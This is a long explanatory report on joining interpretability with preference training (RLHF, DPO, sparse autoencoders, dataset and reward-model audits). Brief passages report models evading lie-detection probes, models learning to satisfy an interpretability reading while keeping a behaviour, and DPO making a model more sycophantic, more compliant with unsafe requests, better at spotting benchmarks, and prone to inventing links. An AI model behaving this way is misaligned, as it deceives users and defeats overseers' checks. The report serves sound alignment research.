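# Can interpretability and preference-based alignment be combined?

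## Preference training, interpretability and the reasons for joining them

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes similar answers more likely. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model has learned from the numbers inside the network, the choices the model makes or the data it was trained on. Interpretation-based alignment uses the findings to decide how to train or change the model.

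The usual form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as three steps: teach a model to follow instructions, train a second network on human comparisons to score answers, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Preference training is now one stage among several. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, uses about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Whatever a researcher finds inside a finished model may therefore come from any of these stages or from pretraining.

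### From comparisons to a trained model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference pair. A student asks how to deal with a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and includes a draft. The other advises the student to "just say you were busy". The labeller prefers the first. The dataset stores the prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice, but not the reason for it.

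To train on such picks, one needs a model of how they come about. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the judge usually but not always picks the answer with the higher score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With a gap of 0 the judge picks either answer half the time. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older idea in choice theory: the judge perceives each score with some random noise added and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. (The noise has to follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, for the formula to come out exactly.)

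The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing rewards across different prompts means little.

A network called the reward model estimates these scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with one small layer added on top, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. If the reward model scores the polite answer one point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts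 the weights to reduce that gap.

Next comes the policy, meaning the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the trained policy than under the starting model. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy would soon produce strange answers with undeserved high scores. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

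This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

For example, two possible answers might have starting probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards 1 and 0, with β = 0.5. The first answer's weight is 0.2 × e², about 1.48, and the second's is 0.8 × 1. Their sum, Z, is about 2.28, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. This mixture scores about 0.41 after the penalty, which is higher than either keeping the starting probabilities or always giving the first answer. Keeping the starting probabilities gives an average reward of 0.2 and no penalty, for a total of 0.2. Always giving the first answer gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of about 0.8, for a total slightly below 0.2. A smaller β reduces the penalty for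 moving away from the starting probabilities, and at β = 0.1 the first answer's probability rises above 0.999.

An answer's final probability depends on both its reward and its probability under the starting model. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the reward.

This is easy to calculate when there are only two possible answers, but for language Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the scores and adjusts the policy to make answers with higher scores more likely.

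Rafailov and colleagues simplified the process with direct preference optimization (DPO), which works out the reward from the change in each answer's probability. If training multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), then an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much its probability has grown, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only that difference. In the example, the first answer's probability grew 3.24-fold and the second's shrank to 0.44 of its old value. Half the difference between the logarithms of those numbers is 1, the original reward gap. DPO therefore trains no separate reward model. It uses the stored pairs to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measuring both against the starting model. Its updates are largest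 for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. The same formula could also be used to recover a reward from a policy that someone else has trained.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF. Lambert reports that it did slightly worse in later comparisons. One suspected reason is that DPO optimizes only the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The probabilities of both often fall, the rejected one's further, and some of the lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared. Another suspected reason is that the training answers often come from other models. DPO remains popular because it is simple, and Lambert thinks the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

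### Reading a model's internals

While a language model processes a text, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The reward model already uses these to compute its score. Its last layer multiplies the activations at the final token by learned weights and adds up the results. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active when the text was about the bridge.

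A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from a model's activations. The simplest kind converts a weighted sum of the activations to a probability, much as the reward model's last layer and the Bradley–Terry formula do together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes lie detection, in which researchers train probes to flag false statements as a model generates them. These probes are reasonably accurate, but they struggle with sophisticated deception and with models trained to evade them. A more basic limit is that a probe can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use.

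Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from the few that aren't. Its training penalizes rebuilding errors and the use of too many features at once. People or another model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on the open model Llama-3-8B and labelled its features with an automated pipeline. It found that a dataset of chat conversations gave the most useful features for chat applications.

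Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, or remove that direction, and observe how the output changes. In the best-known demonstration, recalled on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at an artificially high level, and Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

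A direction can control a model's behaviour without having one fixed meaning, so successful steering doesn't establish that the direction is the concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it. In a second experiment, two directions each steered the model toward their own task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third. Hewitt optimized these directions to behave this way, so the results don't show that ordinary features are equally unreliable. Still, the possibility that a direction has several meanings complicates efforts to name a feature and then build it into training.

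### Single neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons were hard to interpret. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are the wrong unit for human understanding because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers must then separate the concepts before they can study them.

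That view lost ground during 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish the older view, argued in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field had misread its own examples. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on the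 threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one open model, its error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a judge model, which could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

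In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers usually do, though generally better than a keyword search, and they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

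*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the Cammarata essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read.

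Neurons are convenient for someone looking for preferences in a model because they are already part of the network and don't require a second model to extract them. But most probes and steering methods work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to be packed together in the residual stream even if the neurons are clean, which limits this advantage.

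### What each side lacks

Zeng and colleagues plausibly attribute the preference in the late-assignment example to politeness and professionalism, but the preferred answer is also longer and contains a draft that the student can copy. A reward model could give this pair a gap of 1 whether it has learned to score length or politeness. More data will separate the two only if it includes pairs in which the shorter answer is the politer one. Until then, the single number doesn't show which quality earns the reward, and the policy will produce more of whichever one does. Lambert lists a bias toward long answers among the known complications of RLHF.

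In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue more generally that RLHF shapes what a model outputs but doesn't determine how the model arrives at it, so acceptable answers can rest on bad reasoning. They propose using interpretability to direct preference training at particular internal mechanisms. This is a position paper from a company that develops interpretability methods, and it provides a reason to combine interpretability with preference training more than evidence that the combination works.

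The case for combining preference training with interpretability has become stronger as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, because a judge who compares two answers sees only the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now wants to use interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

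Interpretability has the opposite shortcoming, since finding out what a model has learned doesn't change the model. In this report, a "reading" is any claim about what a model represents or prefers, whether it comes from the model's internals, its choices or its training data. If a reading shows that length drives the reward model's scores, the reward model will still reward length as before. Someone has to decide whether that is a fault, since longer answers are sometimes better, and correct it if it is, for example by changing the labels or adjusting the score.

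### Training on explanations

The idea of putting explanations into training is older than RLHF for chatbots. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a version for ordinary classifiers in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). They explained a prediction by its input gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the prediction. A person marked the parts that should be irrelevant, and training penalized large gradients there. In one test, they put grey squares in the corners of images of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the correct digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the squares and did badly in the test, while one trained with the penalty used the digit itself.

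As in the late-assignment problem, the label fits two explanations and an extra signal selects one of them. This case was easier because the squares had a known location and someone knew beforehand that they were irrelevant. Politeness, by contrast, has no fixed place in a text, and the unwanted quality in a preference dataset may be one that nobody has thought of.

Writers on AI safety applied the idea to systems with goals. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) opens with a scheme that combines reinforcement learning with transparency tools, which people would use to look inside the agent for signs of deception. At the time, people could learn little about a large language model from such tools, so the scheme was a plan for when the tools improved.

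Proposals of this sort contain two claims that need separate tests: that a reading can reveal what a model has learned from its comparisons, and that using the reading improves training. Either could be true without the other. A preference for longer answers might show up plainly in a reward model, yet better data might remove it with less effort than any correction based on the reading. Conversely, Hewitt's directions change behaviour reliably but have no single meaning for a reading to reveal. To test the first claim, one can plant a preference in a model and see whether the method finds it, or check the reading's predictions on new cases. To test the second, one can compare the method with ordinary preference training on the same data and budget. Training a model against a reading can also make the reading less reliable, because the model may learn to produce the desired reading while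 keeping the behaviour.

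## Reading a preference dataset before training on it

The dataset is the cheapest place to look for what a model will learn, because it can be examined before paying for a training run. A single pick, like the one in the late-assignment example, doesn't show whether the labeller cared about politeness or length. But across the many thousands of picks in a dataset, one can see which qualities tend to be more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

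### Concepts that predict the labels

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find these qualities without listing candidates in advance. The method starts from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to summarize what a text means. It subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to summarize how the two differ, then trains an SAE on these differences. The SAE is tiny by the usual standards, with 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair. A feature's value can be positive or negative, so a positive value might mean that answer A uses more emojis and a negative value that answer B does.

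A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of the feature. To check the description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits it better. The team keeps a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

The features so far describe how the answers in each pair differ, without using the labels. These differences limit what a model can learn from the dataset. If both answers in every pair are polite, the labels can't show whether people prefer politeness. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed their labellers to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and the answers differ mainly in style and in whether the model engages at all with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment prompted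 one model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ more in content.

The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, the team fits

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, with named quantities in place of the hidden reward gap. The number β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when the two answers are equally long.

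In the 2025 workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, just 5–10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that embeddings can predict across six datasets. In the full paper, which covers seven datasets, the features achieve 84% of the embeddings' improvement over guessing and 67% of the improvement of a reward model trained on the same labels. The 67% is an average, and the figure varies widely between datasets. It is 93% for LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The method therefore describes people's tastes in open-ended conversation better than preference data in general.

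On LMArena the strongest preference is against refusals. At equal length, refusing lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raise it by 19. When Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs behind the refusal feature, they found that voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe content over a correct refusal. HH-RLHF's labellers tend to prefer the opposite, and complying with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix several preference datasets, and mixing these two would train the model on contradictory preferences.

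The team then trained a reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It got 8.9% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Next they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and performance on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, showed no clear change.

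This is good evidence that the feature found harmful pairs, but the experiment only compares swapping their labels with leaving them alone. An ordinary safety classifier might have found the same pairs. Swapping the labels improved a reward model, but the experiment did not include training a chatbot with that model.

### Written principles instead of features

An older method asks a language model for the reasons directly, without using an SAE. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution, and its judgements become training data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process, starting with the judgements and looking for a short list of principles from which a language model could reproduce them.

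The model first reads one pair at a time, with its label, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then tests each remaining principle on the whole dataset. For every pair, the model picks the answer the principle favours or marks the principle as not applicable, and the method counts how often the picks match the labels. It discards principles that don't help and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Performance fell on every dataset when the team left out testing and filtering, so a language model's first guesses at a labeller's reasons are not reliable enough to use on their own.

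It is hard to show that the principles add anything when the model already shares the labellers' preferences, so Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human comparisons. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. Given one extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% on pairs it hadn't seen. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the test measures both the constitution's quality and the model's ability to follow it.

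Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten concepts per dataset. Controlling for length and the method's other concepts, 43 of the SAE's 50 concepts significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena's preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown formatting. It tends to find broader principles than the SAE, such as answering the question with specifics. Both sets of concepts contributed when the team combined them in one regression, so using both methods is reasonable. Inverse Constitutional AI also works with very little data. Findeis and colleagues extracted personal constitutions for two LMArena users from 9 and 12 votes, although they had too few votes to test whether the constitutions predicted new ones.

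### Predicting what the model will learn

A developer wants to know which of these concepts the model will pick up. Usually, as Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes, a score falls after DPO and the developer has to guess which of 260,000 preference pairs caused it. In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, a team centred on Goodfire, published a way to predict before training what the model will learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* takes its features from the model that is about to be trained, after instruction training but before DPO. The idea is that preference training mostly strengthens or weakens concepts the model already has.

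Their SAE has about 65,000 features. The main text and the appendix differ on which layer the SAE is applied to and which texts it was trained on, so anyone repeating the work would have to resolve this. Many features are too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the team clusters those that tend to be active together. They then look at the data in two ways.

One procedure starts from the answers and finds where in the dataset the labels favour a given concept. It uses 814 clusters of answer features and sorts the preference pairs into 512 groups by which concepts appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won. Pairs in which one answer refuses and the other contains graphic content can therefore be in the same group whether the refusal wins or loses, and one can then check which side usually wins there. Grouping pairs by what the winning answer contained would have made the test simply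 recover that sorting rule.

For each pair, the procedure calculates how far a cluster leans towards the chosen answer. A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of an answer's tokens. Suppose a cluster has ten features, of which four are present only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer. The lean is (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.30. Features present in both answers, or in neither, add nothing. The score for a cluster in a group of pairs is then

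Δ = average lean inside the group − average lean outside it

If the average lean is 0.30 inside the group and 0.05 in the rest of the dataset, Δ is 0.25.

Subtracting the outside average removes the part of the lean that is not specific to the group. Chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer answers tend to activate more features, so almost any concept would then lean slightly towards the chosen side in almost any group. With this much data, even a lean of 0.05 could look significant if it were compared only with zero. However, a concept favoured equally everywhere gets a Δ of zero, even though the model may well learn it, so one also has to look at the plain average lean.

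The 814 clusters and 512 groups make more than 400,000 combinations, and some will have a large Δ by luck. The team therefore splits the data in half, recalculates Δ on each half and keeps a combination only if the sign agrees. Goodfire's public viewer for the results marks the combinations that pass this check with a tick. The check is a weak filter, since pure noise would pass about half the time. The ranking is stricter because it uses the smaller of the two halves' effects, so a combination needs a large effect in both halves to rank high.

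The other procedure starts from the prompts. It clusters features that are active on similar prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts express a cluster most strongly, and measures how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in those pairs, again compared with the rest of the data. This helps when the same behaviour is good for some prompts and bad for others. If chosen answers contain more refusals across the whole dataset, the labels could be rewarding refusals of dangerous requests or of harmless requests for advice. Movva and colleagues' SAE takes only the answers as input, so it can distinguish these cases only to the extent that an answer reveals its prompt.

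### The test on Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues tested both procedures on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the open preference dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. They needed the individual preference pairs, a model from just before preference training, and the training recipe. Ai2, the institute that built Dolci, publishes all three. Few developers do, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on most commercial models.

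After training the model with DPO, the team gave prompts from Dolci to both the original and the trained model. They ran the SAE on the answers and compared the change in each cluster with the change they had predicted from the data. R² was 0.9 for the answer-feature procedure, meaning that its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes, and 0.58 for the prompt procedure.

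DPO trains on these pairs, so some agreement was expected, but it wasn't guaranteed because DPO can also shift probability to answers that nobody compared. An R² of 0.9 suggests that, on these prompts, the model mostly changed in the ways predicted from the pairs. It doesn't show that the reading is complete, because the same SAE was used to measure both the prediction and the outcome. A behaviour with no SAE feature would be missing from both and couldn't lower the score.

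The most worrying prediction was that Dolci teaches compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. In one example, the model refused and redirected the user before DPO, but afterwards it followed the request more closely and added disclaimers. Two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, also refused harmful requests less often. They refused harmless requests less often too, which is an improvement. The data may therefore teach models to refuse less in general, rather than to help with harmful requests in particular.

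The prompt procedure found stranger and more specific lessons. After DPO, the model was more likely to adopt the user's framing of speculative physics questions than to correct it, a form of sycophancy. It wrote more fan fiction on questionable themes and got better at recognizing which benchmark a question came from, which makes later test scores less trustworthy. It also added more links when users asked about sensitive topics, and almost all of these links were invented. A developer looking only at average scores could easily have missed these changes.

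### Rare behaviours and labels written by a model

These local lessons come from small parts of the data. Bhalla and colleagues note that a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of Dolci (some 260 pairs), and they suggest this is why the prompt procedure predicts less well. A cluster that small may not change the model noticeably. The other methods are even less suited to rare behaviours. At its default setting, Inverse Constitutional AI would discard any principle relevant to fewer than about 26,000 of Dolci's pairs. Movva and colleagues chose 32 features partly because adding more didn't improve prediction, but using 128 on Community Alignment gave 72 distinct concepts instead of 24. A safety team may want to know about a concept even if it adds almost nothing to average accuracy.

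The concept names are another weak point, because language models write them. In Movva and colleagues' method, the average correlation between a feature's values and a model's judgements based on its description is 0.33, so many descriptions fit only loosely. Bhalla and colleagues use GPT-5-mini, which names a group of pairs after reading the last 600 characters of each of 50 prompts from the group. A bad name doesn't change Δ, but it could lead people to fix the wrong thing, because they use the names to decide what to fix. Both teams advise looking at the examples themselves.

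### Correlation and the raters' reasons

A well-named concept can predict the labels without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest this is because the users hadn't asked about sustainability. It seems less likely that the labellers don't care about the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

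Some labellers in that dataset explained their choices in writing, which allows a partial check. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. So the features often capture something the labellers had in mind, although people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. Findeis and colleagues point out that different constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and they warn against reading any of them as a labeller's actual reasoning.

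Not knowing the labellers' reasons matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because the model never sees those reasons either. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with the labels. A reward model could, for example, learn to give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, even where the user has asked about it. The reasons matter when someone wants to correct the data, because the right correction depends on what the labellers meant.

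Most of the preferences in Dolci have no human reasons behind them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the main method, which takes the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. For the reasoning version of the dataset, these were Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The version for ordinary chat models adds pairs ranked by a language model. When the strong model's answer is chosen automatically, nobody has judged that particular answer to be better, and a model trained on the pairs can learn any habit that distinguishes the strong model from the weaker one.

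One could record the reasons for labels when making them, instead of guessing at them later. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu (2026) has a language model classify fixed attributes of each prompt and answer, then uses explicit rules to turn the attributes into a preference. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored attributes and see which rule decided it. The attributes may still be wrong, as Lyu acknowledges. The approach also works only for qualities that someone thought to include, and it can't help with existing datasets.

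### Behaviour far from the training prompts

Bhalla and colleagues measured their R² values on prompts taken from Dolci itself. It is not yet known whether such predictions hold for behaviour on prompts very different from those used in training. The safety results are somewhat encouraging, since the benchmark questions came from elsewhere and the model refused fewer of them, as predicted. But harmful requests in a benchmark look much like those in Dolci, and the prediction gave only the direction of the change.

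Two of the team's other findings show how a prediction could be wrong. The model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before DPO and changed only slightly afterwards, so anyone who read the physics cluster as a sign of growing sycophancy everywhere would have predicted too large an increase. A prediction could also be too low, as with fan fiction, where the behaviour still increased somewhat after the team had filtered matching examples out of the preference data. They found a much larger cluster of such examples in the data used for the earlier instruction training, and they suspect that other, related preference pairs strengthened what the model had learned there. If so, reading the preference data alone can miss part of the cause.

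*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training can pass on a tendency to agree with the user even when the data are neutral. The experiments include Dolci and other pairs that contrast a strong Qwen model with a weak one. If the answers contain no visible flattery, a list of the concepts that separate them may not reveal this risk.

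Little earlier work settles the matter. The LessWrong post *Where do LLM values come from* observes that fewer studies try to predict a model's behaviour from its post-training data than try to predict how well it will learn the data. A convincing test would fix the prediction before training and then check it on unrelated prompts. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test close to this, in which a language model reads the dataset and predicts what surprising change in behaviour, if any, it will cause. A judge then compares the predictions with the trained model's answers. Running SAE-based predictions through the same test would also show whether they are better than a careful reading of the examples.

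## Reading a reward model, and building one that can be read

Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, can score answers to the same question differently. When the question is what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Google's Gemma scores variations of "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scores "freedom" highest. Studying the dataset couldn't have revealed this difference, because both models were trained on it. Anyone who wants to know what a reward model rewards has to examine the model too, or build one that is easier to examine.

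### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found the disagreement by scoring every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this with ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. The Llama models have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary and the Gemma models about 256,000, many of them fragments of words or computer code. Because they scored every token, they didn't have to guess beforehand which answers would get strange scores.

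One small Gemma reward model gives one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Its lowest scores go mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model from the same developer gives most of its lowest scores to pieces of code, but "homosexuals" has the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear more often in the unsafe answers that labellers rejected, so the model learned to penalize the words themselves. Developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm this.

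The team also replaced "greatest" with "worst". If the score measured only how good a thing is, the ranking should roughly reverse. Instead, many tokens score badly on both questions, and a few, including "sonder" and "depends", score well on both. When the question is about the greatest thing, the scores also separate positive words more finely than negative ones. The team suggests this may be because labellers usually say which answer is better and never which is worse, leaving reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where safety training needs them to be precise. They didn't test this by changing the labellers' question.

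Common words tend to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word is, this effect was significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, but in only two for the "best" question. It may be left over from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict common words more often.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree no more than chance. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, or about 65% of pairs. The visitors ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" about 200th, while the models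 on average ranked them 320th and 6,591st. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The visitors were volunteers who saw pictures as well as words, so a gap between them and the models isn't necessarily the models' error. The disagreement among the models is a clearer problem, because their developers intended them all as stand-ins for human preferences. A policy trained on one could turn out differently from a policy trained on another, but it's unclear how differently, because the study trained no policies and reward models don't usually score single words. The team did search for longer answers that one of the Gemma models would score highly, using a method from jailbreaking research that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The search produced ungrammatical strings about love and imperfection,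 which a policy trained with no KL penalty might also drift towards.

### What the starting model contributes

A reward model begins as a copy of a language model, and the love-and-freedom result suggested that some of its values come from that language model. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested this with two word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and abilities ("success", "skills"), and the other communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). The team used 54 versions of the question, half positive, such as asking for the greatest thing ever, and half negative, such as asking for the worst. On the positive versions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed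 on the negative versions, as one would expect if the models really differ in what they value.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others with that much data. Another developer's pair of models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that developer's method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities and may have preserved the bias with them.

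The same difference is present in the language models before any reward training. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the relation behind DPO, in which the change in an answer's log-probability from one model to another acts as a reward. If p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, then log q − log p is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Rare tokens spoil this measure, because a token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a huge reward although neither model would ever produce it. The team therefore weighted the difference by the average probability:

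score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

A token with probability 0.1 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama scores 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48. The rare token scores almost zero.

To test the score, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The score recovered those words better than the other measures they tried. When they compared the ordinary Gemma and Llama models across about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. Developers tend to pick a starting model for its performance, but their choice also determines some of the reward model's values.

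### Features that change the score

Scoring tokens shows which answers do well, but not what in the network produces the score. In a LessWrong post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs looked for the cause in a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using SAEs with about 32,000 features each at six layers. Removing the features one at a time would have taken too long, so Riggs first used attribution patching, a faster approximation that uses gradients to estimate how much the score would change without each feature. Riggs then ran the full test on only the 300 most promising features.

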